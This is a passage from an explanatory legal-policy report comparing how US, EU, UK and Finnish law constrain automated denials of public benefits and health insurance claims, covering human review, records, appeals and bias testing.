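Here L is the person's loss from a wrongful decision, Δp is how far the safeguard lowers the chance of one, and c is its cost. Suppose a hearing before each denial costs $200 and prevents every mistake, and a wrongful denial does $1,000 of harm. In the running example, 11.1% of denials are wrong, so a hearing is worth $111 on average, less than it costs. For people with two surnames, 37.5% are wrong, so a hearing is worth $375, more than it costs. But the Court said in *Mathews* that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a court would probably use the average, and people with two surnames would get no hearing in advance.

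The justices also noted that the overturn rate depended on the method of counting. The government had reversed 58.6% of the decisions people appealed, or 3.3% of all decisions. The Court thought such figures rarely show whether a process is fair.

Courts still apply these cases to automated systems, as the Missouri food aid lawsuit shows. But the Constitution binds governments, so it doesn't help someone whose employer's health plan refuses a claim. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same rights as people already receiving a benefit, though many lower courts have said they do. The Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment mainly forbids intentional discrimination, so a higher error rate for one group would not by itself violate it.

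### Who may refuse medical care

CMS has restricted automated denials in Medicare Advantage since January 2024. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an insurer can't use software that ignores the patient's circumstances to decide that care is medically unnecessary, and a health professional must review every denial for lack of medical necessity. Under CMS guidance, an insurer may consider a predicted length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone. Patients accuse UnitedHealth of using nH Predict in roughly the way this guidance prohibits.

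Critics find the rule too vague to enforce. *AI-Generated Denials*, a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites a Senate subcommittee's complaint that CMS had not been specific enough about how insurers should keep predictions separate from decisions about patients. The note argues that CMS should make insurers disclose more about their denials and make appeals easier.

Other patients have less specific protection. In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make each denial, but the rules don't mention software. Employer plans must give members a "full and fair" review, and federal regulators have not explained what that means when AI is involved. Most workers with employer coverage are in plans their employer funds itself, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules.

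By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the model for several of them. Under SB 1120, only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history and can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. The software must not discriminate, the insurer must periodically review the software's accuracy, and regulators can inspect it.

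Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares other states:

- Arizona requires a medical director to review each prior authorization denial individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The wording applies to a nurse's advice as well as a machine's.
- Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to deny, delay or change care based solely on an algorithm.
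- Indiana, in March 2026, barred automated systems from reducing the payment level of a claim on medical grounds unless a person has reviewed the patient's record.

KFF adds that Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit these systems at any time, while Utah makes insurers disclose that they use them.

Arizona and Indiana come closest to describing what a reviewer must do. A ban on relying "solely" on software is weaker because, as Green warned, adding a person who clicks "confirm" satisfies it. Nearly all of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer that refuses a claim because a document is missing, or because it has confused two patients, may not need a clinician.

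### Rules for federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets rules that federal agencies must follow for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as a person's access to government services. It can be high-impact even if an employee oversees it and approves its output.

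Before using such a system, the agency must test it and assess its effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and offer people a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

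The memo's exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are exempt, but the six-year, six-state WISeR program would be hard to describe that way. The memo doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food aid.

The 2024 memo that this one replaced told agencies to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. The current memo mentions civil rights and unlawful discrimination but no longer explicitly calls for that comparison. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) argues that officials need more detailed governance tools before they can act on high-level principles. For a benefits agency, one such tool might be a template that lists which groups to compare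 and how large a gap requires action.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, which would have required organizations to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination by their software. The state never enforced it. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower law to replace it, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). CFO Dive (2026), a business news site, reports that the new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination.

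The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has one of the best definitions of human review in any statute. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But people get this review only if they ask, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

If Ana Ruiz Soto lived in Colorado, she should receive, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. She could ask which version of the software the agency had used and where its data came from. The answer might lead her to the state wage database, but she would have to request her own data to find the other woman's $1,900. She could then have the wages corrected, but not the risk score. The agency would have to keep records for three years.

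Several exemptions could leave out the systems that have done the most harm. The law doesn't treat fraud prevention activities as "consequential decisions", which may exclude a system like Michigan's MiDAS. It exempts simple spreadsheets that need human analysis, which might include the spreadsheet formula Idaho used to set care budgets. Organizations subject to federal health privacy law, including health insurers, are mostly exempt too. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and it isn't clear that this includes a state agency.

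Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing it. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Even so, Colorado does more than California to protect people on public benefits. DLA Piper (2026) notes that California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover neither public benefits nor insurance.

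### Scores and explanations under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies usually rely on the last exception.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the "solely" loophole in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency scored her, and the agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare score could count as a decision if caseworkers nearly always followed it, as the Polish clerks did when they changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles.

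In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what explanation was owed to a customer after a phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how the check had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see. For Ruiz Soto, this right is more useful than Colorado's notice, because an honest explanation would have to include the wages.

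### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from tax, welfare and other agencies to pick people for fraud investigations. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021), the legislation allowed 17 categories of data and did not require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them. The government kept the risk model secret even from the judges.

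Six organizations, including a trade union, brought the case against SyRI, and they did not have to identify anyone who had wrongly lost a benefit. The state's secrecy about how SyRI worked counted against it because the court could not verify that the intrusion on privacy was justified. The judges also saw a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants, and noted that officials had used SyRI only in poor neighborhoods.

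Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the ruling depended on the details of SyRI and settles little about fraud detection in general. The court declined to decide whether Article 22 applied. It also found only a risk of discrimination, because nobody had the data to measure actual discrimination.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. For private health insurance, its high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment but not claims decisions. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties from August 2 of that year to December 2, 2027. Authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

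Developers will have to examine their data for bias and build systems that record events automatically. They must also design the systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. An agency will have to choose overseers who have the training and authority to overrule the system. Public bodies must assess how a system would affect people's rights before they first use it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

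Agencies need to keep the logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. Robodebt letters concerned income from up to five years earlier, so an investigator in a similar case could find that the logs had been deleted long before.

The definitions of AI in the Act and the White House memo leave out software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas care tiers would probably all have been exempt. Article 22 of the GDPR covers such software because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

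### The United Kingdom and Finland

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened Article 22's limits on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also counts a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so clicking "approve" without reviewing the case should not be enough.

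Finland chose almost the opposite approach. Under rules in force since May 2023, a public authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment, or if a person has already made that judgment. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on the law, so a machine-learning model cannot make the decision. The authority must document the rules, tell people that the decision was automated and let them ask for a correction if the decision goes against them.

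Finland's ban on learned models would prevent an agency's system from learning a bias against people with two surnames from old files, but people could still write a bad rule, such as one that looks up wages under the first surname only. Finland's duties to document and check the rules therefore matter as much as the ban.

### Four duties compared

| | Human review | Records | Reasons and appeal | Testing between groups |
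|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Impartial official at a hearing | Decision rests on hearing evidence | Notice and hearing, sometimes only afterwards | None |
| Medicare Advantage | Health professional reviews clinical denials | General rules only | Written reasons, automatic outside review | Proposed for AI in 2024, never adopted |
| US federal agencies | Oversight suited to the risk | Assessments and waivers | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Monitoring for civil rights violations |
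| California (SB 1120) | Clinician makes clinical denials | Software open to inspection | Under existing insurance law | Ban on discrimination, periodic accuracy reviews |
| Colorado, from 2027 | On request, if commercially reasonable | Three years | Notice in 30 days, right to correct data | None |
| EU, GDPR | Limits solely automated decisions | General data protection records | Explanation, right to contest | No specific duty |
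| EU, AI Act, from December 2027 | Trained person who can overrule | Automatic logs, at least six months | Explanation on request | Data checked for bias, rights assessment |
| United Kingdom | On request | General data protection records | Information, right to contest | Equality duty on public bodies |
| Finland | Needed where a case requires judgment | Documented rules | Notice of automation, request for correction | Quality checks, not specific to groups |

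### Protection for people who never complain

The table mostly supports the claim that the law gives more protection to people who complain than to groups that don't know they have been harmed. In the running example, only 120 of the 6,000 wrongly denied people with two surnames appeal. If the 6,000 used their other rights as rarely, 98% of them would get nothing from Colorado's human review, the GDPR's right to contest or the AI Act's explanations.

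Rules that require a clinician to review every denial help people who don't appeal, but only one case at a time and only if the clinician notices the mistake. Few rules require anyone to look for patterns across denials. The strongest American example is the federal requirement that states audit a random sample of unemployment denials every year, which predates the debate about AI.

A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act addresses bias more directly but wrongly focuses on the inputs to decision tools. It requires health programs with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That search would have missed the algorithm that ranked patients by medical costs, because its developer had left race out.

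British public bodies have a broader duty to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to check whether facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Ed Bridges, who sued, did not have to prove that the software was biased. But the duty doesn't guarantee that an agency will check for bias. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions had still not tested its benefit fraud model for differences by race, sex or religion.

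Europe gives groups more legal protection than the United States does, at least on paper. In SyRI and the British police case, the courts allowed a challenge before anyone had measured the harm. But the AI Act's duties to check for bias are still a year away and untested.

### The dispute over stricter rules

Agencies' oldest objection is cost. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court warned that money spent protecting people who are probably ineligible might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that if governments could not easily stop payments, they would investigate people for longer before starting them. Both are risks for a program with a fixed budget. In the running example, though, reviewing every denial would probably cost less than the benefits eligible people would otherwise lose.

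Insurers have a harder time arguing against human review in principle. Their trade association says they already keep algorithms out of clinical denials, and KFF reports that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review such denials. If they keep that promise, a law requiring it should cost them little. The law would also give patients a way to enforce the requirement, which they lack under a voluntary pledge.

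Governments also argue that openness helps people cheat. Dutch ministers refused to describe SyRI's risk model even to parliament, for fear that fraudsters would learn to avoid it. Letting a judge or regulator see the secret information and decide what to release, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, addresses much of that concern.

The sharpest disagreement is over testing for differences between groups. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's original law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" is too vague. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case and argued that a duty to prevent unintended differences by race or sex violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

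The argument is stronger against some remedies than others. An agency takes race into account if it reweights its training data by race or sets different cut-offs for different racial groups. But an agency that measures its error rates and then repairs a faulty matching program applies the same rule to every claimant. A law could require agencies to measure their error rates and leave existing discrimination law to govern which remedies they may choose.

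The White House says a patchwork of state AI laws holds back American companies, and it wants Congress to override the ones it considers burdensome. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't cancel a state law, and that states are making up for the lack of enforceable federal rules.

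By late October 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). A bipartisan House proposal from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those "related to AI development". A law about who may deny a claim might survive because it regulates how insurers use AI rather than how developers build it.

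The White House's framework would leave in place general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, but KFF considers it unclear whether rules on coverage decisions would qualify. If they didn't, people who buy their own insurance in California or Arizona would lose the explicit limits on automated denials and have to rely on general rules about fair claims and appeals. Medicare Advantage patients would keep their federal right to a professional's review.
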